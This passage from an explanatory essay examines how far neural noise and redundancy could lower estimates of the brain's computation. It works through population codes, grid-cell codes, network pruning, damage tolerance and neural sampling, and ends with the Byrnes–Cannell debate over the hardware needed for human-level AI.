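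*Predictive coding in balanced neural networks with noise, chaos and delays* (Kadmon, Timcheck and Ganguli, 2020) shows how noise and delays reduce this advantage. In its model, feedback strength sets how strongly the network reacts to an error in its estimate. When feedback is strong, the variance caused by noise falls in proportion to 1/(N × feedback strength), where N is the number of neurons. The typical error is the square root of this variance, so it falls as 1/N only if feedback strength grows in proportion to N.

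Delays limit how strong the feedback can be. A late correction acts on an error that may already be gone, so strong feedback overshoots and the network begins to oscillate. The stronger the feedback, the shorter the delay needed to cause oscillations. For random noise, the best feedback strength is half the level at which oscillations begin.

Suppose signals take 1 millisecond to reach other neurons, and a neuron's voltage responds to its input with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. According to the formulas by Kadmon and colleagues, the best feedback would cut the noise variance to about an eighth of its value without feedback. A thousand neurons would then be as precise as about 8,000 without feedback. But this ratio depends on the delay and not on the number of neurons, N, so the error still falls only as 1/√N.

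Feedback is better at reducing irregular activity that comes from the network's own disordered connections, because those fluctuations are slower. Some noise can also help by keeping neurons from synchronizing, which allows stronger feedback. *Optimal noise level for coding with tightly balanced networks of spiking neurons* describes a best noise level for spiking networks with delays.

Precisely timed spikes could also achieve an error of 1/N without this kind of feedback. But *The impact of spike timing precision and spike emission reliability* finds that each time the network doubles in size, the precision of all its spikes must also double, and its neurons must fire more reliably.

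It is uncertain how closely real circuits resemble these networks. Zhu, Ocker and Rosenbaum (2026), in *Empirical scaling laws in balanced networks with conductance-based synapses*, note that most cortical recordings show average spike-count correlations of at least 0.1 to 0.2. That is more than a hundred times the correlations in Boerlin and colleagues' simulations. However, a network that accurately tracked a noisy input would reproduce the input's noise in many neurons at once, so high correlations do not rule out an efficient network. Its feedback still could not remove information-limiting correlations already in its input.

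### Grid codes and random codes

Some codes can make errors shrink even faster. A grid cell in the entorhinal cortex fires whenever the animal is at any of many regularly spaced places, so one cell's firing is not enough to determine which of them the animal is at. But different groups of grid cells have different spacings, and their combined firing can identify a single place.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three groups have spacings of 11, 13 and 17 centimetres, and each signals how far the animal is past the last place in its pattern. At 50 centimetres along a track, the readings are 6, 11 and 16. The same combination first recurs 11 × 13 × 17 = 2,431 centimetres later. A fourth group with a spacing of 19 centimetres would increase that distance to about 46,000 centimetres. Each added group multiplies the range, so the ratio of range to precision grows exponentially with the number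 of groups.

The code can use the extra range to correct errors. If the track is only 100 centimetres long, most combinations of readings match no place on it. Suppose noise changes the third reading from 16 to 1, which is a shift of 2 centimetres because the readings start again at 17. No place on the track fits all three readings, but 50 centimetres fits best. A downstream circuit can find this best fit by adding up how well each possible place agrees with each reading.

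*Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues, 2026) credits Sreenivasan and Fiete with showing that grid cells form such an error-correcting code. It lets the brain track the animal's position with high resolution despite substantial noise. According to Zlokapa and colleagues, the code can make errors exponentially small while each neuron still contributes a worthwhile amount of information.

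But grid cells also use a lot of repetition. Zlokapa and colleagues cite estimates of about ten spacings, each repeated roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times. In their own design, ten spacings with 3,000 repetitions each could tolerate realistic levels of noise and synaptic failure. That is 30,000 noisy signals for one value, about as many as in von Neumann's bundles. In a real brain, cells with the same spacing fire at different locations, so they are not all exact copies. Still, finding an efficient code in the brain does not show that the code needs every neuron it uses.

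A code may not need such regular patterns. In *Random compressed coding with neurons*, Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues (2025) studied neurons whose tuning curves rise and fall at random. If the curves change quickly, a small change in the stimulus alters many firing rates, so the population can signal fine differences. But two very different stimuli may happen to produce similar firing patterns, and a little noise can then cause a huge error.

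Smoother tuning curves make huge errors rarer but make similar values harder to tell apart. With the best balance between the two, accuracy improves exponentially with the number of neurons. Blanco Malerba and colleagues also analysed recordings from monkeys' motor cortex and found signs of this kind of code. If they are right, irregular tuning that seems like a flaw may help make a population of neurons precise.

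An efficient code needs fewer neurons to hold a value but may need more neurons to use it. For example, comparing three readings with 100 possible places takes 300 connections. A computer that already stores the place doesn't need those connections, so a program could still save a lot of computation by skipping the steps that decode and correct the value.

### Cheap, imprecise channels

A brain that could build precise neurons might still compute more efficiently with noisy ones. Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, argues that the most efficient computation mixes analog and digital methods and spreads information over many wires. Each wire should have an optimal signal-to-noise ratio, which need not be high. He thinks this design is an important and underrated reason the human brain can run on only 12 watts.

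Splitting information across several noisy channels can take less energy than sending it through one precise channel. Suppose, for illustration, that a channel's energy use is proportional to its signal-to-noise ratio S, measured as a ratio of powers. In the standard formula for a channel with random noise, each use carries ½ log₂(1 + S) bits. Sending five bits through one channel then requires an S of 1,023, whereas sending one bit through each of five channels requires an S of only 3 per channel, or 15 in total.

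Maintaining a channel also takes energy, however little information it carries. If that adds 3 units per channel, the total is 1,026 units for one channel, 30 for five and 40 for ten channels of half a bit each. Five channels use the least energy in this example, because adding more increases upkeep by more than it reduces the energy needed for precision.

Sarpeshkar (1997), in *Efficient precise computation with noisy components*, developed this argument alongside an electronic version of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies. The electronic cochlea has 117 stages and handles sound intensities spanning six orders of magnitude on less than half a milliwatt. The biological cochlea spans twelve orders of magnitude on an estimated few tens of microwatts.

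Each of the five low-energy channels carries a different bit, so removing any of them loses information. Five averaged copies of a one-bit channel would use the same energy but carry only 2 bits. So Sarpeshkar's argument can explain why the brain uses many imprecise neurons, but it is no reason to expect most of them to repeat one another. A program could combine the five bits into one variable, which would lower the estimate for the channels by a factor of about five, not thousands.

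### What an efficient code leaves to discount

The table shows how many neurons different codes would need to represent one value. It assumes each neuron averages one spike per integration window. The delay is the 1 millisecond used above, and the figure of 0.1 bits per neuron is invented.

| How the neurons work together | Neurons for 1% error | Neurons for 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
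| Feedback with a delay | 1,300 | 130,000 |
| Feedback without a delay | 100 | 1,000 |
| Exponential code, 0.1 bits per neuron | 67 | 100 |

If one variable replaced the whole population and took as much computation to update as one neuron's firing decision, the number of firing decisions should be divided by these same numbers. The codes differ more in how far they reduce the count of synaptic events. If each neuron in one population had a 0.1 probability of connecting to each neuron in another of the same size, the count at 1% error would be divided by 10 million for plain averaging and by about 450 for the exponential code. The figure of 450 leaves out any extra neurons that decode and correct the value.

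Nobody knows where most of the brain falls in this table. If it mainly averages, noise could justify a very large discount wherever a circuit needs high precision. If its codes are close to the best possible, the discount for noise would be a factor of tens or hundreds in these examples, and requiring ten times the precision would raise it by only about half. Von Neumann's factor of 28,000 is consistent with this, because it applies to one design with particularly demanding voters and is not a proven minimum for every design. Attributing a discount of that size to noise therefore requires showing both that the brain's neurons are noisy and that the brain is far from the theoretical optimum.

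## What else the apparently spare neurons may do

A circuit with more neurons than it needs to average out noise may use the extra ones for something else. For example, they can serve as basis functions that help compute complicated functions. They may also help the circuit learn or protect it against damage, and some theorists think that neurons' variability represents uncertainty. A program that replaced the circuit would have to do some of these jobs but not others, so the population discount depends on which jobs the neurons do.

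### Extra neurons for learning

Adam Marblestone, a research scientist at Google DeepMind when Carlsmith consulted him, suggested one reason the mechanistic estimate might be too high. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, he said the brain might have so many neurons and synapses because they make it more likely to find a solution while learning. Once the brain has learned, a program might approximate the result with much less computation. He also thought that online learning (learning from each experience as it happens) might be the hard part that requires so many neurons. His own best guess remained 10 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event.

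Researchers can test the first idea in artificial neural networks, which run on hardware with practically no noise. If these networks also learn better with more units than a task requires, the extra units must do something other than average out noise. To know how many units are enough for the task, researchers train a "student" network to reproduce the answers of a small "teacher" network.

Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, trained student networks with as many hidden units (those between input and output) as their teachers. Each student could in principle match its teacher perfectly, but many got stuck, and success became rarer as the teachers grew. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, and it stalls when no small change helps. With a two-unit teacher, for example, both of the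 student's units may copy the same teacher unit and leave the other unmatched.

In *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) trained a student network with ten hidden units to match a teacher network with two. Eight of the student's units formed two groups, each of which did the job of one teacher unit, and the other two cancelled each other out. Recordings from this network would show groups of redundant units, much like a population code, even though there was no noise to average away.

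Wider students also needed fewer training steps. More units can divide the work in more ways, so random starting weights are more likely to be close to a perfect solution. Sharing the work can also make the error more evenly sensitive to the different weights, so that one step size works for all of them. But a hidden layer eight times as wide, the most that Sareen and colleagues tried in their main experiments, takes at least eight times as many operations per step.

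These results support Marblestone's suggestion, but they don't show that learning requires thousands of units for each one the task needs. Sandbrink and colleagues raised the success rate substantially without adding units, by letting the output weights change faster and the units' thresholds change more slowly. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) finds that only mild oversizing is needed to reach the best solution in a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. Noise in the training data tends to raise the number of units required, but with a good learning rule, a brain might still need few spare neurons for learning.

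### Why a discount could hold for running but not for training

Engineers can often remove, or prune, many of a trained network's connections with little loss of accuracy. Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a smaller subnetwork that could learn the task equally well by itself, in no more training steps. But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that nobody has found a practical way to identify these subnetworks before training. A network may therefore need its extra connections only until training reveals which connections matter.

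Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, measured the effects of pruning language models during training. They started with models of 58 to 468 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and removed 20% to 80% of the connection weights. Final performance depended on the average number of parameters during training, not on the number left at the end.

Suppose a network keeps all its connections for the first quarter of training, loses them steadily until 80% are gone, and trains with the remaining 20% for the last quarter. It has, on average, 60% of its original connections during training. By this result, it should perform about as well as a network that had 60% of the connections throughout. Training either one takes about the same amount of computation, but running the pruned network afterwards takes only a third as much.

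The estimate could be lowered for such connections if a program only has to do what the brain has already learned. A program that had to learn the same things from scratch would need the larger network for much of its training. Even for a program that doesn't have to learn, the reduction in these experiments is modest, since removing 80% of the connections divides the operations for them by five.

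More training can sometimes substitute for a larger network. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares pruned language models with small models trained from scratch. The pruned models did better when the small models got only as much training as the pruned models received after pruning. When the small models got extra training to match what the original large model had received, they overtook models that had lost whole structural parts, but not models that had lost individual connections. An animal can't always get more experience, so it may need spare neurons to learn quickly, even if a program could manage with fewer units and more training.

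The two kinds of pruning also affect the brain's operation count differently. Removing scattered connections reduces the number of synaptic events but not the number of neurons whose firing has to be determined. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) reports an exponential theoretical gap between the two kinds of pruning.

This is hard to apply to people mainly because the brain keeps learning. Carlsmith argues that an estimate covering every task the brain can perform has to include learning new ones. Adult brains also don't seem to shrink to a pruned size. He cites a study of adult mice in which the cortex that processes whisker signals lost 26% of its dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where many synapses form, and grew 19% new ones over 18 months. In the monkeys that Liu and colleagues trained, redundancy grew with learning.

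However, later learning may need less capacity than early learning. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) finds that after a language model's initial training, adjusting a random subset of its parameters is enough for reinforcement learning, provided the subset is large enough. If the brain is similar, a program that started with an adult's abilities could keep learning with only some of its connections adjustable. It would still need to run all the connections that its existing abilities depend on.

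### Tolerance of damage

Neurons die, and injuries can destroy many at once, so a brain may benefit from having spares. If some neurons serve only as spares, a program that does the brain's work can leave them out, because a computer can restore lost data from a backup.

In theory, protecting a signal against random losses need not take many extra neurons. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, found that networks developed more redundant codes when trained with more dropout, a method that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. Suppose a signal passes through ten layers that each lose 20% of their units. By their formulas, a code with no redundancy would preserve only 11% of the information, whereas a good error-correcting code could reliably carry 80% of the original capacity through all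 ten layers. Adding about 25% more units would restore the full capacity.

Carlsmith describes several people who kept some abilities despite missing large parts of the brain. The most extreme cases involve the cerebellum, which contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A very few people have no cerebellum. Some reportedly have only mildly reduced intelligence or none of the expected loss, but others have severe cognitive impairments, and movement can suffer too. These cases suggest that some kinds of thinking don't require the cerebellum, but not that its neurons duplicate those elsewhere in the brain. A program that had to perform surgery or write calligraphy might still need to replace the cerebellum's functions.

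In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the cerebrum, usually to stop severe seizures. Carlsmith gives a comparison of IQ for 53 of the 71 patients in one study, and in 34 of them it changed by less than 15 points between surgery and follow-up. This implies that one half can support much of a person's thinking, but that would justify lowering the compute estimate by only a factor of about two. The removed or disconnected half was also diseased, so it may have contributed little before the operation.

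Alzheimer's disease provides some evidence against large redundancy. One study found that patients with dementia had lost many neurons in the hippocampus and cortex, while people who had the disease without symptoms had not. If most of those neurons had been spare, we might expect to find people with large losses and no symptoms. But the disease may also impair thinking in ways other than killing neurons, so the study does not show how many neurons a healthy brain could lose without symptoms.

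None of these cases tests the kind of redundancy that would justify a very large discount. Suppose 1,000 neurons represent the same variable with a noise correlation of 0.01. Losing 900 at random would raise the error by only about 35%, because the effective number of independent neurons would fall from 91 to 50. If the whole brain worked this way, people should be able to lose nine neurons in ten, scattered evenly, with only a moderate loss of precision. Removing one half of the cerebrum is very different because it takes away entire circuits and leaves others intact.

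### What happens when a few neurons are stimulated

If a downstream circuit simply averages thousands of neurons, changing the activity of a few should make little difference. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues, 2020) tested how few activated neurons a mouse can notice. The researchers trained mice to lick when light activated chosen neurons in the whisker area of the cortex. With 200 neurons targeted, the mice licked on 88% of trials, compared with 11% without stimulation.

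They then targeted smaller groups, down to five neurons, and measured how many actually became active. The mice could detect about 14 active neurons, and activating more than about 37 hardly improved their performance. The detection threshold fell with practice. In earlier experiments, animals could sometimes detect electrical stimulation of a single neuron, depending on the cell type and the timing of its spikes.

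A simple sum over a very large group could not explain this sensitivity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a downstream circuit adds up the spikes of 10,000 neurons for half a second, and each neuron fires once per second on average. The total averages 5,000 spikes. If 14 neurons fire five extra spikes each, the total rises by 70, which is about one standard deviation of the total if the neurons are independent, but only a tenth of one if every pair has a correlation of 0.01. To notice the 14 neurons reliably, the mouse would have to use a smaller group or weights that cancel much of the shared noise.

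Still, the experiment does not show that each neuron is irreplaceable. The researchers chose neurons that carried enough of a light-sensitive protein and did not try to target the same ones from day to day, so many different sets of neurons could produce the same behaviour. For this task, a program could replace the individual neurons with a count of active ones. This simplification might lose much more if the mouse had to tell which neurons were active, not just detect that some were.

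Individual neurons can also affect the activity around them in distinct ways. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) stimulated 54 neurons in the visual cortex of resting mice, one at a time. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other recorded neurons fired more, although a neuron of this type connects directly to only 5–8% of similar neurons nearby. A computer could use the other neurons' activity to identify, far more often than chance, which of up to ten neurons had been stimulated. If the stimulated neurons were interchangeable copies, their effects should have been more similar.

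But a distinct trace may not affect behaviour, which Ribeiro and colleagues did not measure. In Boerlin and colleagues' network, delaying one spike changed the order of all later spikes without affecting the estimate they represented. Stimulation may also make single neurons seem more influential than they are. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, point out that a stimulated neuron was much easier to identify than one that fired naturally. They suggest that stimulation typically pushes the network away from its usual activity. A program could reproduce that usual activity while responding quite differently to stimulation.

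### Neural variability as random sampling

Hoyer and Hyvärinen proposed in 2003 that neural variability could represent uncertainty, whereas the experiments so far treat it mainly as an obstacle. Suppose an animal sees an edge in fog. The edge could be tilted at 45 or 50 degrees, but 80 is very unlikely. According to the sampling hypothesis, the population's activity at each moment represents one possible angle, drawn at random according to its probability. The less certain the animal is, the more the activity varies. Averaging away this variability would discard the animal's information about how uncertain it is.

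Sampling would also give a brain a reason to devote many neurons to one quantity. If the animal's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the average of ten independent samples typically differs from the best estimate by 1.6 degrees. If one group of neurons can produce a new sample every 20 milliseconds, it would need 200 milliseconds to produce ten, whereas ten groups working in parallel would need only 20.

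A program could draw the same samples with a random number generator, which takes few operations if the distribution is simple. If 1,000 neurons formed ten groups of 100, the program would need ten random numbers to replace them. That would reduce the number of firing decisions by a factor of about 100, compared with a factor of 1,000 if a single number could replace all the neurons.

Alternatively, the program could calculate the probabilities directly. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, it only has to store a mean and a variance. Suppose two independent clues give estimates m₁ and m₂, with variances v₁ and v₂. The best combined estimate is

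combined estimate = (m₁/v₁ + m₂/v₂) ÷ (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

and its variance is 1 ÷ (1/v₁ + 1/v₂). This takes a handful of operations and no random numbers, so the discount could be larger than with sampling.

Direct calculation becomes impractical when many uncertain features depend on one another. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million possible combinations, and each could have its own probability. Sampling avoids listing them all because it mostly draws the likely ones. A program might then have to draw samples too, or find an approximation that loses little accuracy, though it could still use one number where the brain uses a group of neurons.

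Some observations fit the hypothesis. Ribeiro and colleagues note that neurons are known to vary less during sensory stimulation, as they should if a stimulus makes the animal less uncertain. Luczak and colleagues (2009, cited by Farrell and Toyoizumi) reported that spontaneous activity outlines the range of possible sensory responses. A brain might produce such activity if it sampled from its expectations without a stimulus.

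Neither observation is strong evidence for sampling. A stimulus could suppress a network's internal fluctuations whether or not they represent anything, and spontaneous activity may resemble sensory responses because the same connections shape both. Ma, Beck, Latham and Pouget (2006) proposed a different code, in which one burst of activity across the population represents the whole range of probabilities. In this code, more spikes generally mean more certainty, as in the averaging formula for independent neurons. If they are right, neurons can represent uncertainty even though their variability is ordinary noise, and a program could store the mean and variance without drawing samples.

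To tell these ideas apart, researchers would have to change how uncertain an animal is without changing how strongly its neurons respond, then check whether the variability changes. Even if it did, this would not show that all of the variability represents uncertainty, because random channel openings and synaptic failures would produce some anyway.

### Are neurons too costly to be idle?

Carlsmith would find it very surprising, from an evolutionary perspective, if large parts of the brain that use a lot of energy were strictly unnecessary. Lennie estimates that the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain, uses about 28% of its energy to keep neurons at their resting voltage and another 26% on spikes and their aftermath. Even a neuron that did nothing useful would therefore use energy, so natural selection should favour animals without it.

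This argument is stronger for some types of neuron than for others. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but uses less than 10% of the brain's energy. The average neuron elsewhere must therefore use more than 30 times as much energy as the average neuron in the cerebellum, so natural selection favors removing surplus neurons much more strongly outside the cerebellum. Those neurons probably also account for most of the mechanistic estimate, since the cerebellum's most numerous cells have comparatively few synapses.

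The usual reply is that evolution may have had no more efficient way to make the brain reliable. It had to work with slow, unreliable cells and couldn't redesign the brain from scratch. The human genome can hold at most about a gigabyte, far too little to specify each of the brain's 1e14 or more synapses. Growing many roughly similar neurons may have been easier than building a few precise ones, which would fit Noorman and colleagues' finding that larger ring circuits need less exact tuning. Such neurons would be worth the energy they use in an animal, but a computer would not need them.

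Biology can sometimes achieve reliability without large populations of neurons. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons in the stomach produce the rhythms that control its muscles. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, gene expression in corresponding neurons varies a lot between crabs, but expression levels are correlated within each crab. Marblestone took this to mean that many combinations work and that the cells have mechanisms for finding one. Such self-adjustment corrects for differences between components, not for random noise from moment to moment, so it may not help a cortical circuit that has to signal a value precisely within a tenth of a second.

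If the gains from averaging level off at 50 to 100 neurons, averaging also cannot explain groups of thousands. The remaining neurons are less likely to be surplus because maintaining them takes resources. If they are backups in case of damage, a program can still leave them out. But if they help the brain learn, the estimate of the brain's computation should be lowered by less, unless the program can do the same work with less computation.

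## What the discount does to whole-brain estimates

Dividing one group's operation count by 100 lowers the whole-brain estimate by a factor of 100 only if the same discount applies to every other group. The table shows how uniform discounts would change Carlsmith's range and what each discount would require.

| Discount | FLOP/s for the whole brain | Neurons per variable, if the discount covers the whole brain | Least share of operations eliminated | What it assumes |
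|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e13–1e17 | 7 or fewer | None | Neurons do different jobs, or merging them saves nothing |
| 10 | 1e12–1e16 | 25 | 90% | Almost every area has small groups of interchangeable neurons |
| 100 | 1e11–1e15 | 100 | 99% | The weaker patterns in recordings don't affect behaviour |
| 1,000 | 1e10–1e14 | 590 | 99.9% | Large groups carry one variable each, and a program never needs their neurons individually |

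The group sizes follow from the earlier formulas, with a connection probability of 0.1, one spike per second and a window of a tenth of a second. They assume that synaptic events and firing decisions each make up half of the count, as they do at both ends of Carlsmith's range. They also assume that every variable affects every other, and that updating one takes as much computation as one neuron's firing decision. The groups could be smaller if each variable depended on only a few others.

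### When part of the count cannot be reduced

One discount is unlikely to fit the retina, the cerebellum and the frontal cortex equally well. If a program has to keep a share u of the operations and can apply a discount D to the rest,

whole-brain discount = 1 ÷ (u + (1 − u)/D)

If the mechanistic estimate is 1e15 FLOP/s and 20% of it is irreducible, that part takes 2e14 FLOP/s. With a discount of 10 on the rest, the total is 2.8e14 FLOP/s, which is 3.6 times lower than the original estimate. A discount of 100 on the rest lowers the total by a factor of 4.8, and a discount of 1,000 by 4.98. No discount on the rest can lower the total more than fivefold, because the irreducible part stays the same. In this example, the size of the irreducible part matters much more than whether the reducible groups contain hundreds of spare neurons or thousands.

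The part that a program has to keep should be measured as a share of the operations, which can differ from its share of the neurons or synapses. If firing decisions make up half of all operations and take the same number for every neuron, then the cerebellum's firing decisions make up 40% of the total, because it has 80% of the neurons. This is true even though most of its cells have few synapses. A program that had to keep those operations could lower the total by a factor of 2.5 at most.

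### Counting the same saving twice

A forecaster should apply a discount only to the kind of operation count it was calculated from. This is easy to get wrong because other corrections may already have lowered the count.

The correction for firing rate is the largest of these. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the human brain at 8.6e16 to 1.7e18 FLOP/s. It assumes that each spike takes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs and that neurons fire as fast as they physically can, 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. At one spike per second, the estimate would fall to 8.6e13 to 8.6e14 FLOP/s, a drop of 1,000 times or more, even if no neuron were redundant. Carlsmith's range already assumes low firing rates, so lowering it again for this reason would count the correction twice.

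A discount calculated for busy neurons is also too large for quiet ones. The discount of 3,000 for the spiking network that multiplies two numbers holds only at 50 spikes per second. At one spike per second, it would lower the estimate to 113 FLOP/s, but the direct program needs 4,000. The low end of the table has the same problem, because it assumes 0.1 spikes per second. At that rate, groups of 100 neurons would lower the total by a factor of 18 instead of 100, and a discount of 100 would require groups of 250.

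A forecaster who corrects for failed synaptic releases can discount the same noise twice. Suppose 1,000 spikes arrive at the synapses of a group of neurons, but only one in five releases any transmitter. At one FLOP per arriving spike, the count is 1,000 FLOPs. A program that computes the group's variables directly needs 10, so the discount is 100. Now suppose a forecaster lowers the count to 200 because failed releases need no arithmetic, then divides by 100 on the grounds that unreliable synapses force the brain to use many neurons. The result is 2 FLOPs, a fifth of what the program needs. The discount of 100 already included the 800 failures, so only a discount of 20 is left after the first correction. Carlsmith counts every arriving spike, so his range does not include this correction, but a forecaster who adds it has to reduce the discount by the same factor.

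Noise is also part of the reason that low-precision operations may be enough to model a neuron. Koch's figure for the resolution of a neuron's voltage, which is one reason to think 8-bit operations would be precise enough, comes from comparing the smallest change in the voltage with the size of the noise. A forecaster who converts the count into 8-bit operations has therefore already lowered the estimate somewhat because neurons are noisy. A variable that replaces 10,000 independent neurons can be 6.6 bits more precise than any one of them, so it may need 16-bit operations. On a chip that performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, this would halve the factor by which the replacement reduces computing time. The effect would be smaller if the neurons shared much of their noise, because averaging them would then add fewer bits of precision.

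### The retina as a check

Researchers can compare a cell-based estimate of the retina's computation with the computation used by a program that does part of the same job. The human retina has roughly 100 million cells, most of them light receptors. Many retinal cells signal with continuous voltages instead of spikes, so a cell-based estimate has to include the computation for updating each cell. At Carlsmith's 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the total is 1e10 to 1e14 FLOP/s.

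In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the task instead. According to Carlsmith, he treated the retina as detecting edges and motion, and found that each such operation took about 100 calculations in his work on robot vision. He divided the image into a million patches, one for each fibre of the optic nerve, and assumed ten operations per patch per second:

1,000,000 patches × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 1e9 calculations per second

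The cell-by-cell count is 10 to 100,000 times higher than Moravec's estimate, but this gap does not measure how much the retina averages away noise. Each fibre of the optic nerve is the axon of a ganglion cell, one of the retina's output neurons. Moravec gave each fibre its own patch, so his estimate doesn't merge any ganglion cells. It requires less computation because it replaces the circuits that feed them. The cell-by-cell count also includes the light receptors, whose work a camera does before a vision program starts.

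Moravec's operations also cover only part of what the retina does. Carlsmith lists other functions, such as anticipating motion, signalling when an expected flash doesn't appear, and suppressing vision during rapid eye movements. The retina also adapts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. Ten images per second is also too few, because people can see flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, as Moravec acknowledged.

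Programs that predict the responses of real ganglion cells need far more computation. Carlsmith describes a neural network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues that takes about 2e10 FLOP/s to predict a single salamander ganglion cell's response to natural scenes. Additional cells add little computation because they enlarge only the last layer, so 2,500 cells would take 2.24e10 FLOP/s, or about 1e7 each. At that rate, a million cells would need 1e13 FLOP/s, or 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The retina's apparent discount could range from 100,000 to 0.001, depending on which program one chooses and how much computation one assigns to each cell.

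Moravec scaled his retina figure up to 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Meister is sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit. But applying a population discount to Moravec's 1e14 would count the same reduction twice, because his method already counts the operations a program needs instead of cells.

### Byrnes's hundredfold reduction

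Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applies this kind of reduction to the whole brain in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gives a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough to run, at human speed, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do science as well as John von Neumann.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate, which he narrows to 1e13–1e14 synaptic events per second at one FLOP each. He then discounts that by "maybe a factor of 100", a figure he says he gives without justification. That would leave 1e11–1e12 FLOP/s, but he keeps 1e14 as a very conservative upper bound.

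The factor of 100 is meant to cover the difference between simulating neurons and programming the brain's learning algorithms directly. Byrnes compares this to the difference between using a laptop to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator and multiplying two numbers on the laptop directly, which is much faster. In December 2025, he added the example of emulators for the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. A perfectly faithful emulator struggled to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, but in the 1990s, emulators good enough to play the games had run on 25-megahertz PCs, whose clock speed was 120 times lower.

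The cruder emulators generally needed patches for particular games. A program that kept only a population's main variables might likewise work most of the time and fail in unusual situations. The console's parts are reliable, however, so although the example supports leaving out unnecessary detail, it is not evidence about how many neurons the brain uses to average out noise.

In the comments, Byrnes guesses that a programmer could one day write a single unit that does whatever a cortical minicolumn does, without simulating the minicolumn's roughly 100 closely connected neurons. Replacing each minicolumn this way would divide the number of firing decisions by 100 if the unit took no more computation to update than one neuron. If the unit had to keep track of twenty variables, the reduction would be closer to fivefold. He also speculates that one functional connection might use 100 synapses,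 with ten neighbouring synapses in each of ten minicolumns.

### Cannell's case that the extra synapses save work

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, accepts 1e14 synaptic events per second as a reasonable median. But in his replies to Byrnes, he argues that the brain's large number of synapses makes it more efficient. He thinks the brain's language areas compute much the same thing as a large language model, but with a bigger, sparser circuit in which only a few connections are active at a time. The language model is more compact, but it uses all its parameters for every word. Cannell thinks the sparse circuit saves energy and computation, and that its size also helps it learn from less data.

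If he is right, merging groups of neurons into fewer, busier units could reduce the memory a program needs but increase its operations. The discount would then be small, or even below 1, in circuits whose neurons are mostly silent.

Byrnes tests this against GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He estimates that one pass forward and back through the model takes 3e11 FLOPs. If the whole cortex performs 1e14 FLOP/s and a tenth of it handles language and similar thinking, that tenth uses 3e12 FLOPs in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. GPT-3 would then need a tenth as many operations as that part of the cortex, the opposite of what Cannell's argument implies. Cannell estimates about 8e11 FLOPs for GPT-3 and 3e11 to 3e12 for the language areas, which he considers roughly equal given the uncertainty.

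Neither calculation settles the question, because both equate a pass through GPT-3 with a human thought. Byrnes also disputes that the brain and language models compute the same thing. He points out that two different kinds of artificial network can learn similar features in similar layers, so similar activity is weak evidence that the brain and language models use the same algorithm.

David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, argued for the equivalent of 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, about 1,000 times Byrnes's starting figure. For 1e14 synapses, that would be 1e17 FLOP/s. Discounting it by a factor of 100 would give 1e15 FLOP/s, still ten times Byrnes's upper bound.

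### Why memory may not shrink as much

Cannell also objects that a computer has to fetch the numbers it works on. The graphics card in Byrnes's example, Nvidia's RTX 4090, can perform 8.3e13 FLOP/s but read only about 1e12 bytes per second from its memory. If each synaptic event requires reading one byte, 1e14 events per second would require about 100 of these cards, although one card could almost do the arithmetic. The card also reaches full speed only on dense blocks of numbers. Cannell estimates that filling in zeros where neurons aren't connected would raise the requirement to about 1e17 FLOP/s.

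Byrnes answers that a program wouldn't need to store every synapse. He originally estimated that an adult brain holds at most 10 gigabytes of learned information, which the card could read 100 times per second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That much wouldn't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and the card could read it only ten times per second. Cannell replies that the amount of information the brain stores has little to do with how large an efficient circuit must be, since compressed information takes more computation to use.

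A population discount can reduce operations and memory by very different factors. If a program updates slowly changing variables a tenth as often, it does a tenth of the arithmetic but stores just as many weights. By contrast, merging neurons into groups of ten, with the connection probability, firing rate and window used in the table, cuts the number of weights tenfold but does not reduce the operations that replace synaptic events.

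Regular circuits can also save memory without saving operations. If 1,000 cells apply the same filter to different parts of an image, a program can store the filter once but still has to apply it 1,000 times. A computer engineer who replied to Byrnes added that processors working in parallel may each need their own copy of the filter, which reduces the saving. The engineer estimated that 17 Nvidia H100 chips could do the brain's arithmetic, but that holding the brain's 68 terabytes of weights would take about 960 data-centre chips.

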